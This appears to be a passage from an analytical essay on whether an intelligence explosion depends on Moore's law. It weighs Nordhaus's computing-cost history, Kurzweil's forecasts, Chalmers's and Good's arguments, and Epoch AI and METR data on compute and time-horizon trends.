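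### Longer records

The economist William Nordhaus avoided some of the problems with prices by measuring how fast machines performed standard tasks. His paper *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He compared early machines by how fast they added and modern ones by how fast they ran test programs, then linked the measures together. Linking could have introduced large errors, so he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, and the linked index had given a similar figure of 410 billion.

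Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but very unevenly. The table shows his rates converted to yearly growth in computations per dollar.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 23 months |
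| 1975–1985 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

These figures support Kurzweil's most important claim, that growth in price-performance has not always depended on Moore's law. Price-performance was growing more than 50% a year before anyone had made an integrated circuit.

Nordhaus's estimates don't support Kurzweil's claim of steady acceleration since 1910. They show no clear trend before a sharp break around 1944. At one doubling every three years, price-performance would have risen about 2,600-fold between 1910 and 1944, but Nordhaus puts the total gain from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps tenfold. Nordhaus's early data are poor, with only 12 reasonably reliable machines from before 1940 and estimates that differ by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size are far too small to explain the difference.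 After the war, growth slowed for four decades, then jumped, then slowed a little.

The break, which is the biggest change in Nordhaus's record, came during a world war, when several of the main elements of the modern computer appeared. This also casts doubt on an essay that supports Kurzweil. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) claims that depressions and world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. The war may only have brought forward what would have happened anyway, but the data can't show that.

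Another test covers more than computing speed. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used long data series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. Koh and Magee grouped technologies by what they do (storing, transmitting or processing information), so a series can continue when one kind of device replaces another. This makes the data well suited to testing Kurzweil's argument. Nagy and colleagues analysed six trends, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and found that simple exponential growth was a statistically poor fit to all six and that growth had been faster than exponential.

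This is ambiguous support for Kurzweil. Suppose a quantity is flat for 50 years and then doubles every two years for another 50. On a logarithmic scale, a curve that bends upwards would fit the whole century better than the straight line of a single exponential, even though the growth rate jumped only once. Nordhaus's record for computing looks more like this, with a second jump in 1985, than like constant acceleration. Nagy and colleagues were also less confident than Kurzweil, and thought the pattern raised questions about whether past trends were sustainable.

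### From four successions to a fifth

Computing has used five technologies in turn, with a new one replacing the old four times, and Kurzweil infers that a fifth replacement will follow. According to The New York Review of Books, he promised that the next technology would take over "without missing a beat".

If four attempts at something have succeeded and none has failed, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives the next attempt a 5 in 6 chance, or about 83%. But the rule assumes that the four are a fair sample, and Kurzweil's are not. He started from a technology that had improved enormously and looked back at how it had done so, which guaranteed that every succession he found would be a success. A fairer sample would include technologies that levelled off without a successor. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* similarly complains that the many rising charts in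 his 2005 book look cherry-picked, since plenty of other technologies have broken his law. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* accepts that exponential trends are surprisingly common, but it also quotes a book's claim that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical rather than digital devices.

The four successions also account for less of the progress than the chart suggests. In Nordhaus's figures, the median cost of a computation halved about 20 times between hand calculation and the 1970s, a period that includes all four successions. It then halved about 22 more times by the early 2000s, without another succession. Nordhaus attributes the gains of those three decades to improvements in one basic technology, the microprocessor. So the record mostly shows that integrated circuits improved for an exceptionally long time, and it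 provides little evidence about how well their replacement would do.

Past changes from one kind of hardware to the next have not always been smooth, either. The slowest decade since the war, 1975 to 1985, overlaps with the change from separate transistors to microprocessors, though Nordhaus could not work out what caused the slowdown. A slow decade might not prevent a singularity, but it would delay one considerably. At 24% a year, price-performance grows about ninefold in ten years, and at 57% it grows about 90-fold.

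In Kurzweil's example, the successor was already in commercial use when the old technology failed. He expected silicon's successor to be three-dimensional molecular computing, possibly made from carbon nanotubes. He reasoned that although the brain's connections are about ten million times slower than electronic circuits, it outperforms computers because it packs so many connections into three dimensions. In the Edge talk, from the early 2000s, he expected computers to "go to the third dimension" in ten or 15 years. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, and Kurzweil had listed three-dimensional silicon among the possibilities. But leading AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits, not molecular computers. This doesn't settle whether a successor will replace silicon, because silicon is still improving and the pressure to replace it may not have peaked.

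### Checking the forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's 2001 essay predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He also reported that IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer was due to reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005, but the largest supercomputer in November 2006 still ran at only 2.8 × 10¹⁴, according to Nordhaus.

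The AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 provided about 8 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second for $1,000, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for their combined speed and cost. Kurzweil used 2001 dollars, and $1,000 then was worth roughly $1,800 in 2025, so the figure comparable to his is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴. AI chips are the right comparison because Kurzweil assumed that computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

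The size of the shortfall depends on how precise a "calculation" has to be. Epoch AI counts one 16-bit operation as 16 bit-operations. If halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, $1,000 buys twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The last column of the table is based on price-performance continuing to grow 49% a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate.

| Bits per calculation | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall | Doublings short | Years to catch up |
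|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 133-fold | 7.1 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 67-fold | 6.1 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 33-fold | 5.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8-fold | 3.1 | 5 |

Counting 16-bit calculations, $1,000 would not buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain until about 2038, 15 years later than he predicted. Even counting single-bit calculations, which is very generous to him, it would be about eight years late. His fitted curve passes 1.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per $1,000 in early 2017, so hardware at the end of 2025 was roughly nine years behind his schedule.

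A stricter comparison would add one doubling to the shortfall, because each connection in an artificial neural network requires a multiplication and an addition, which chip makers count as two operations. It would also take into account that these are peak speeds, and AI programs usually run well below them.

Nordhaus's rough conversion of 475 computations per floating-point operation doesn't apply here, because Nordhaus measures computations against a person doing arithmetic by hand, not against a connection between neurons. Using it would reverse the result by turning 1.5 × 10¹⁴ into 7 × 10¹⁶, well above Kurzweil's target.

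More importantly, Kurzweil's formula predicts a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and there is no sign of that. Starting from its value for 2001, the formula requires about 22 doublings to reach the target by late 2023. By the end of 2025 there had been about 15, or one every 20 months on average. That is impressive growth, but it is similar to the average of the first three decades after the war. The difference matters more for distant dates. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of the whole human race, 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, around 2049. At a steady growth rate of 49% a year, that would take until about 2096.

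Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain could also be wrong. He said that an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years, but that is true only if growth is as fast as he expected. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the requirement at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which $1,000 in 2001 money already buys. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use an estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹, and the same money would take 34 to 39 years to buy that much if computing per dollar grew 49% a year.

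None of this has much bearing on Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, reports that he has repeatedly predicted AI able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He had already said in the 2001 essay that this would require the right software as well as sufficient hardware. The $1,000 figure is also just a convenient milestone, and AI companies can spend more. At late-2025 prices, 2 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second cost about $240,000, which a company could easily afford if the software were good enough.

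His date for the singularity itself depends more on the pace of hardware progress. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. If that required price-performance to improve a billionfold from its late-2025 level, it would take about 52 years at the recent rate, until around 2078. For the 2045 date to hold without faster hardware progress, most of the improvement would have to come from better software or much greater spending.

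## The case that an intelligence explosion needs no hardware trend

Kurzweil's dates depend on how fast computing gets cheaper, but the statistician I. J. Good argued for a runaway in machine intelligence without relying on any trend. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, his argument applies even with a fixed stock of chips, provided that better design is enough to make a machine more intelligent.

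### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises to the conclusion that there will be AI++:

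1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also applies only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war or a decision not to build such machines could stop them.

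For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can easily improve. With machine learning, for instance, they could look for a better learning algorithm. Brain emulation may be an exception, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a cleverer one.

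The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and AI++ requires a hundredfold increase, it has to hold for 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ is about 107).

None of the premises refers to a hardware trend. Chalmers considers software the biggest obstacle to AI, and he distrusts forecasts that extrapolate from hardware. But his reasons for the word "soon" do involve hardware. He expects AI+ to follow AI quickly, partly because computer technology always advances, and he expects the later steps to be quick because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. The second reason requires fast hardware, but that hardware need not keep improving.

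Chalmers also lists limited resources among the possible defeaters, so a shortage of chips could prevent an intelligence explosion even if all his premises are true.

### Faster designers and better designers

Chalmers separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. This requires processors to keep getting faster, so a permanent hardware stall would rule it out. An intelligence explosion requires better designs, and Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

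He gives an example that combines them. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so without physical limits infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

Now suppose that processors have stopped getting faster. At human thinking speed, each generation takes two years, so the 49 generations that lead to a hundredfold increase take 98 years. If the first machine already thinks 100 times as fast as a human, those 98 subjective years take about one calendar year. On these assumptions, the speed of the initial hardware can make up for a complete lack of hardware progress afterwards.

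### How much hardware already exists

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much additional intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, and he treats this as a question about returns on investment. For replies to claims that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, he refers readers to Chalmers and to a 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

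He says his view does not rely on Moore's law. An AI that could choose between investments would prefer those that pay off quickly. He compares a hundredfold gain in a year with a gain of 0.1% in an hour, which would compound to about 6,300-fold if repeated every hour for a year. He accepts that improvements to the code would eventually run out, but he expects an AI to improve its software and rent more computers long before it waits for a new generation of chips.

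Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of delays with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but about 0.6% of these arrived late, and without them the average would have been below one. The reaction therefore doubled only every two minutes. If each neutron had led on average to 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, better software and rented computers correspond to the immediate neutrons, and new chip factories to the late ones. If an intelligence explosion needed new factories to sustain itself, it could still happen, but it would be much slower and would depend on the chip industry.

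Enough chips may already exist when someone finds the right software, a possibility known as a hardware overhang. The size of the overhang depends on how much computation a human-level mind needs. The table divides the combined speed of the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, about 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, by three estimates of the brain's speed.

| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Human-speed minds these chips could run |
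|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 50 million |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 250,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 5 to 50 |

Running a finished model often uses less than 10% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so the numbers might be a tenth as large or smaller. An AI might also need much more or much less computation than a brain. But on Moravec's estimate there is already a vast overhang, while on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate a quarter's chip production might not be enough to run a single mind.

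An intelligence explosion that needs no further hardware progress might still need an enormous amount of hardware. If it took every AI chip in the world, the end of Moore's law would not prevent it, because those chips already exist. If it took ten times as many, manufacturers could in principle make more chips of the present kind. It would require better chips only if that many present-day chips were too expensive or used too much power.

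Yudkowsky offers some evidence that large gains in intelligence don't require much more hardware. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, an increase that would take four years under Moore's law. He attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, since evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would not have needed millions of years if only size had to change. But the brain grew while its algorithms improved, and Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made a larger brain more worthwhile. Human evolution is therefore weak evidence about what software can do on fixed hardware.

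Computer chess is better evidence. Yudkowsky reports that Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and was rated around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a computer running at 2.4 billion. By the usual formula for chess ratings, Deep Rybka 3 would score about 95% of the points in a match between them, with a fifth of the computation. This shows how much room there was for better software, but humans wrote both programs, so it leaves open whether an AI could find such improvements itself.

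### Where hardware comes back in

The first system may be hard to build without much computation. Good expected electronic pulses to be about a million times as fast as the brain's. Even so, in a passage quoted on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once. But the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" requiring new insight.

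The success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, makes this separation between software and hardware less convincing. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh attributes deep learning's advances largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which need more processing power. If researchers discover good methods by trying them at large scale, they may find the right software only when they have nearly enough hardware to run it. That would leave a smaller overhang than if they could find it at any time.

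A second source of gains is running more copies of an AI and running them faster. *The Singularity: A Reply*, by Chalmers, suggests that even if AI software were close to its limits, speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

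This reply to the limits of software requires a lot of hardware. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so doing five years of work by 200 people in one second takes as much computing power as running 32 billion human-speed minds. Even on Moravec's low estimate, that is over 600 times what the chips in the table could do. Doing the same work in a day would take the computing power of only 365,000 minds, which is less than 1% of the chips' capacity on Moravec's estimate but about one and a half times their capacity on Kurzweil's. A day would still be extremely fast, so Chalmers's point might survive a hardware stall in a weaker form.

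Experiments also take time and computation. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) borrows an argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. Suppose that in the earlier example, a tenth of each two-year generation is spent waiting for experiments, which the AI's faster thinking does not shorten. The 49 generations then take nearly 11 years instead of one. An AI might get by with fewer or smaller experiments, but making it think even faster would hardly help.

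Finally, more intelligent machines might need more computation to run. If each 10% increase in intelligence required 10% more computation, a hundredfold increase would require about 100 times as much, which existing chips might provide. If each 10% increase doubled the computation required, the same hundredfold increase would take 49 generations and require over 500 trillion times as much. On a fixed stock of chips, an AI might then know how to design its successor but be unable to run it. The proportionality thesis would then fail, because it concerns what a system can actually create. Chalmers can leave hardware out of his premises only because this thesis already covers it.

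### Ordinary exponential growth

The computer scientist Ed Felten objects to the word "singularity" in the Princeton CITP blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He argues that growth in machine intelligence will never literally become infinite, because virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offers population as a counterexample, because its growth rate once rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%.

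Thorstad uses world population to show that accelerating growth can end long before it reaches the point its formula predicts. In 1960, researchers fitted the population's accelerating growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example still counts against Felten's generalization.

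Felten then argues that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. Computing power has grown by about 60% a year, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, and he thinks even this has not fundamentally changed human life. But if machine intelligence grew by 60% a year, it would increase a hundredfold in about ten years. So ruling out infinite growth undermines Good's conclusion only if the growth rate is also low.

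In a second post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten gives a reason to expect it to be low. For over 30 years, chess programs' ratings rose in a straight line while both computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. If designing AI is like this, the rate of progress might be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, in which case there would be no explosion, however good the chips were. Suppose an AI with an intelligence of 10 gains one point a year, an AI at 100 gains two and an AI at 1,000 gains three. Getting from 10 to 100 takes about 55 years, and getting from 100 to 1,000 takes about 340. With exponential growth, both steps would take the same time.

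Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A lead of 100 rating points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. An intelligence explosion depends on whether an improvement makes the next one easier to find, and neither scale measures that. Felten says nobody can be sure that machine design resembles chess, though he finds it very plausible.

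### How quickly returns diminish

Walsh similarly objects, without relying on chess, that an AI could improve itself infinitely many times and still approach a limit. In his example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, and the AI never more than doubles its intelligence.

How serious this is depends on how quickly the gains shrink. The table shows where the process ends if the first gain is 10%.

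| Each percentage gain compared with the last | Final intelligence compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 7 times |
| 98% | about 130 times |
| 100% | no limit |

If each gain is half the last, the intelligence explosion ends almost at once. If each is 98% of the last, returns still diminish, but the AI passes a hundredfold increase after about 144 generations. Walsh's argument therefore works only if returns diminish steeply, which doesn't follow from the observation that easy improvements come first.

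He also argues that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning improved speech recognition, but people still had to improve deep learning themselves. This has become less true since he wrote it, because AI agents now help write the low-level programs that AI runs on. Chalmers had partly anticipated the objection. He says the argument can start from a specific ability such as programming, as long as systems that are better at programming can create systems that are better still.

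If Walsh is right, there will be no runaway. He still expects machines to surpass human intelligence, which he predicted was 30 or 40 years away, but he thinks people might have to painfully program much of that intelligence themselves. Vinge's event horizon could therefore arrive without an intelligence explosion.

Walsh also argues that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This counts against expecting a singularity simply because chips are getting faster. It also weakens Chalmers's appeal to faster copies, though he was imagining faster geniuses.

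### Whether the growth assumptions have enough support

Thorstad argues that the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans is so extraordinary that it needs very strong evidence, which its advocates haven't provided. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Besides bottlenecks and physical limits, he stresses that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems, not the people working on them.

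Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis thin. Chalmers points out that a relatively small difference in ability between Turing and an average person enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Turing's success also shows an unusual ability to design machines, which many people of equal or greater intelligence lacked.

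Thorstad then examines an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. If the AI does its own research, its optimization power might be proportional to its intelligence. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

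- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves it, growth becomes infinite in finite time.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI gains the same amount every year and there is no explosion.

Bostrom defends the first possibility partly by appealing to Moore's law. He supposes that AI systems double in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he thinks fits past progress in hardware and software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously, and that millions of times more transistors have not made computers millions of times more intelligent. A hardware trend can therefore be evidence about how hard improvement is, even if an intelligence explosion doesn't need the trend to continue.

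Thorstad's final reason for doubt bears most directly on Moore's law. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence as a whole behaves this way, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. Better algorithms might make up the difference, but Moore's law could not have, even if it had continued indefinitely.

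## The case that the end of Moore's law would only slow AI down

The survey Thorstad cites suggests that steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computation. Many forecasters who treat computation as the main input to AI point out that better chips supply only part of the growth in computation. Companies also buy more chips and run them for longer. On this view, AI would still advance if chips stopped improving, but more slowly.

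### Three factors

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is the product of three things:

training compute = money spent on chips × price-performance × running time

Doubling any one of the three doubles a company's training compute, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that a dollar buys about 43% more operations each year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 49%.

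The cost figure depends partly on how long training runs last, because Epoch AI spreads the cost of a cluster of chips over the training period, so a run that lasts twice as long counts as costing twice as much. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year. After accounting for this, spending on the chips themselves has grown 2.5× a year, and the full breakdown is 2.5 × 1.43 × 1.4, or about 5.

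The breakdown implies that training clusters get about 3.6 times faster each year (2.5 × 1.43). As a rough check, Epoch AI finds that the record for the most powerful data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3× a year.

The table shows what happens if one or both sources of growth stop. "Spending" includes the cost of longer runs.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Growth in five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
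|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance | 5× | 3,125× | 4.3 years |
| Spending only | 3.5× | 525× | 5.5 years |
| Price-performance only | 1.43× | 6× | 19 years |
| Neither | none | none | never |

A 1,000-fold increase in training compute would take a little over a year longer if chips stopped improving, but 15 years longer if spending stopped rising. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

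Longer training runs will at some point stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely, because developers would miss out on better methods that appear in the meantime. On current trends, runs would reach a year in about 2029 (90% confidence interval 2026 to 2036). Compute growth would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year, nearly as large a drop as the end of chip improvements would cause.

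These calculations are rough. The growth rates cover different periods, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for growth in training compute. Even if the cost figure is exact, that range leaves 1.1× to 1.7× a year for everything else. Price-performance also depends on more than transistor size, so the end of Moore's law might remove only part of the 1.4×.

The table also leaves out the effect of a stall in chips on spending, which could be positive or negative. Investors might lose interest if each new model cost more than they had planned. But chips would also stay useful for longer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, since newer chips are cheaper to use. If nothing better came along, companies could keep their old chips until they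 broke and add every new chip to the stock.

### When spending stops rising

Spending cannot more than triple every year for long. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) works out what happens when it levels off. Nesov compares the roughly 24,000 chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with a site in Abilene that he expected OpenAI to have in 2026. The Abilene site would be about 160 times as fast, which is growth of 3.55× a year. Epoch AI's figure is higher, at 5× a year, because it also includes the effect of longer training runs.

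A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimates that Abilene costs $22 billion to $28 billion. At that rate of growth, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then.

In his calculation, once funding stops rising, training systems improve only through price-performance, which grows 1.4× a year. They would get about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until 2050. A stall in chips would matter far more in that second period. While budgets are rising, it would cut growth from 3.55× to about 2.5× a year, but when budgets are flat, it would stop growth entirely. Chip designers also pay for research out of their sales, so flat budgets might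 slow chip improvement too.

Some things would soften the slowdown. If budgets still rose by 10% a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take under 18 years. Chips could also get cheaper without getting better. In the comments, Nesov estimates that chip makers' profit margins are at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, and that eliminating them would save 2.8 years. Another commenter expects AI progress to lag behind computation because companies need time to learn how to use bigger systems. On this view, if the growth of computation slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

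Nesov's projection for 2026 has held up well. He expected about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second at Abilene. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second. His projection for 2028 looks harder to reach at a single site, though companies can train a model across several. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about a quarter of what Nesov projected.

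One of Nesov's reasons for pessimism looks weaker now. He suspected that training models to reason might mostly bring out abilities they already had, in which case its benefits would soon run out. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The index doesn't show where the abilities come from, but the gains have lasted for two years.

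### From slower computation to later capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in computation would delay particular abilities. It uses the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

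Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows with both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computation. New ideas get harder to find, so steady improvement requires exponentially more experiments.
3. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth of effective compute is proportional to theirs.
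4. Time horizons and computation both grew at steady rates for years, which implies that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage.

It follows that if computation grows half as fast, time horizons take twice as long to double. As a formula:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and r measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. The growth rates are logarithmic, so a 100-fold increase counts as twice as much growth as a 10-fold increase. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Better algorithms account for the rest of the horizon's historical growth.

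Whitfill and colleagues tested the fourth step on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families, each made up of models that share the same algorithms but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against training compute was close to a straight line across about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope fitted both families well. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covered only two families and the line flattened slightly at the top.

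Their rule can be applied to the four cases in the table. A doubling time of seven months would lengthen to about nine months if chips stopped improving but spending kept rising, and to about 32 months if spending stopped rising but chips kept improving. If both stopped, algorithms would still improve for a while on the existing chips, but more and more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues base their main scenario on OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending on computation. In that scenario, computation grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon comes seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the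 delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two. All these figures assume that price-performance keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so a stall in chips would add to the delays.

Time horizons have grown faster than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, which could remove some of the delays. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put a one-month horizon roughly eight doublings beyond o1, a model OpenAI released in late 2024. If the slowdown starts in 2028, AI would reach that horizon after it begins at seven months per doubling, in 2029, but at four months per doubling AI would reach it in 2027, before the slowdown could cause a delay.

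The leading companies' budgets also showed no sign of a slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. This is consistent with the OpenAI forecast, in which growth slows only later.

A more important assumption is that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so their model can't be evidence against one. They tried another version in which algorithmic progress also depends on researchers' labour. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of computation then slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that did research could increase the workforce much faster. In this version, a workforce that grew about tenfold a year would roughly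 offset the halving, provided that extra researchers can replace experiments as easily as the formula assumes.

### A forecast that memory would get in the way

The most pessimistic forecasts of this kind have a poor record so far. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin (2023) considered what would happen to AI if Moore's law ended. In one scenario, training compute would hardly grow because memory supplied data too slowly, a problem Dettmers also stresses. Over 20 years, processors had become 90,000 times faster, while the bandwidth of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) had risen only 30-fold. Constantin calculated that a six-month training run already spent about two and a half months moving data.

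She then assumed that companies would let this time no more than double, and that memory would keep improving at its old rate. Under these assumptions, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. By 2030, it could grow 128-fold if processor speed were the only limit, and 631-fold if the trend in AI training continued. In the memory-limited scenario, she wrote, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

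Training compute passed both of Constantin's ceilings within about two years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when she wrote, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many.

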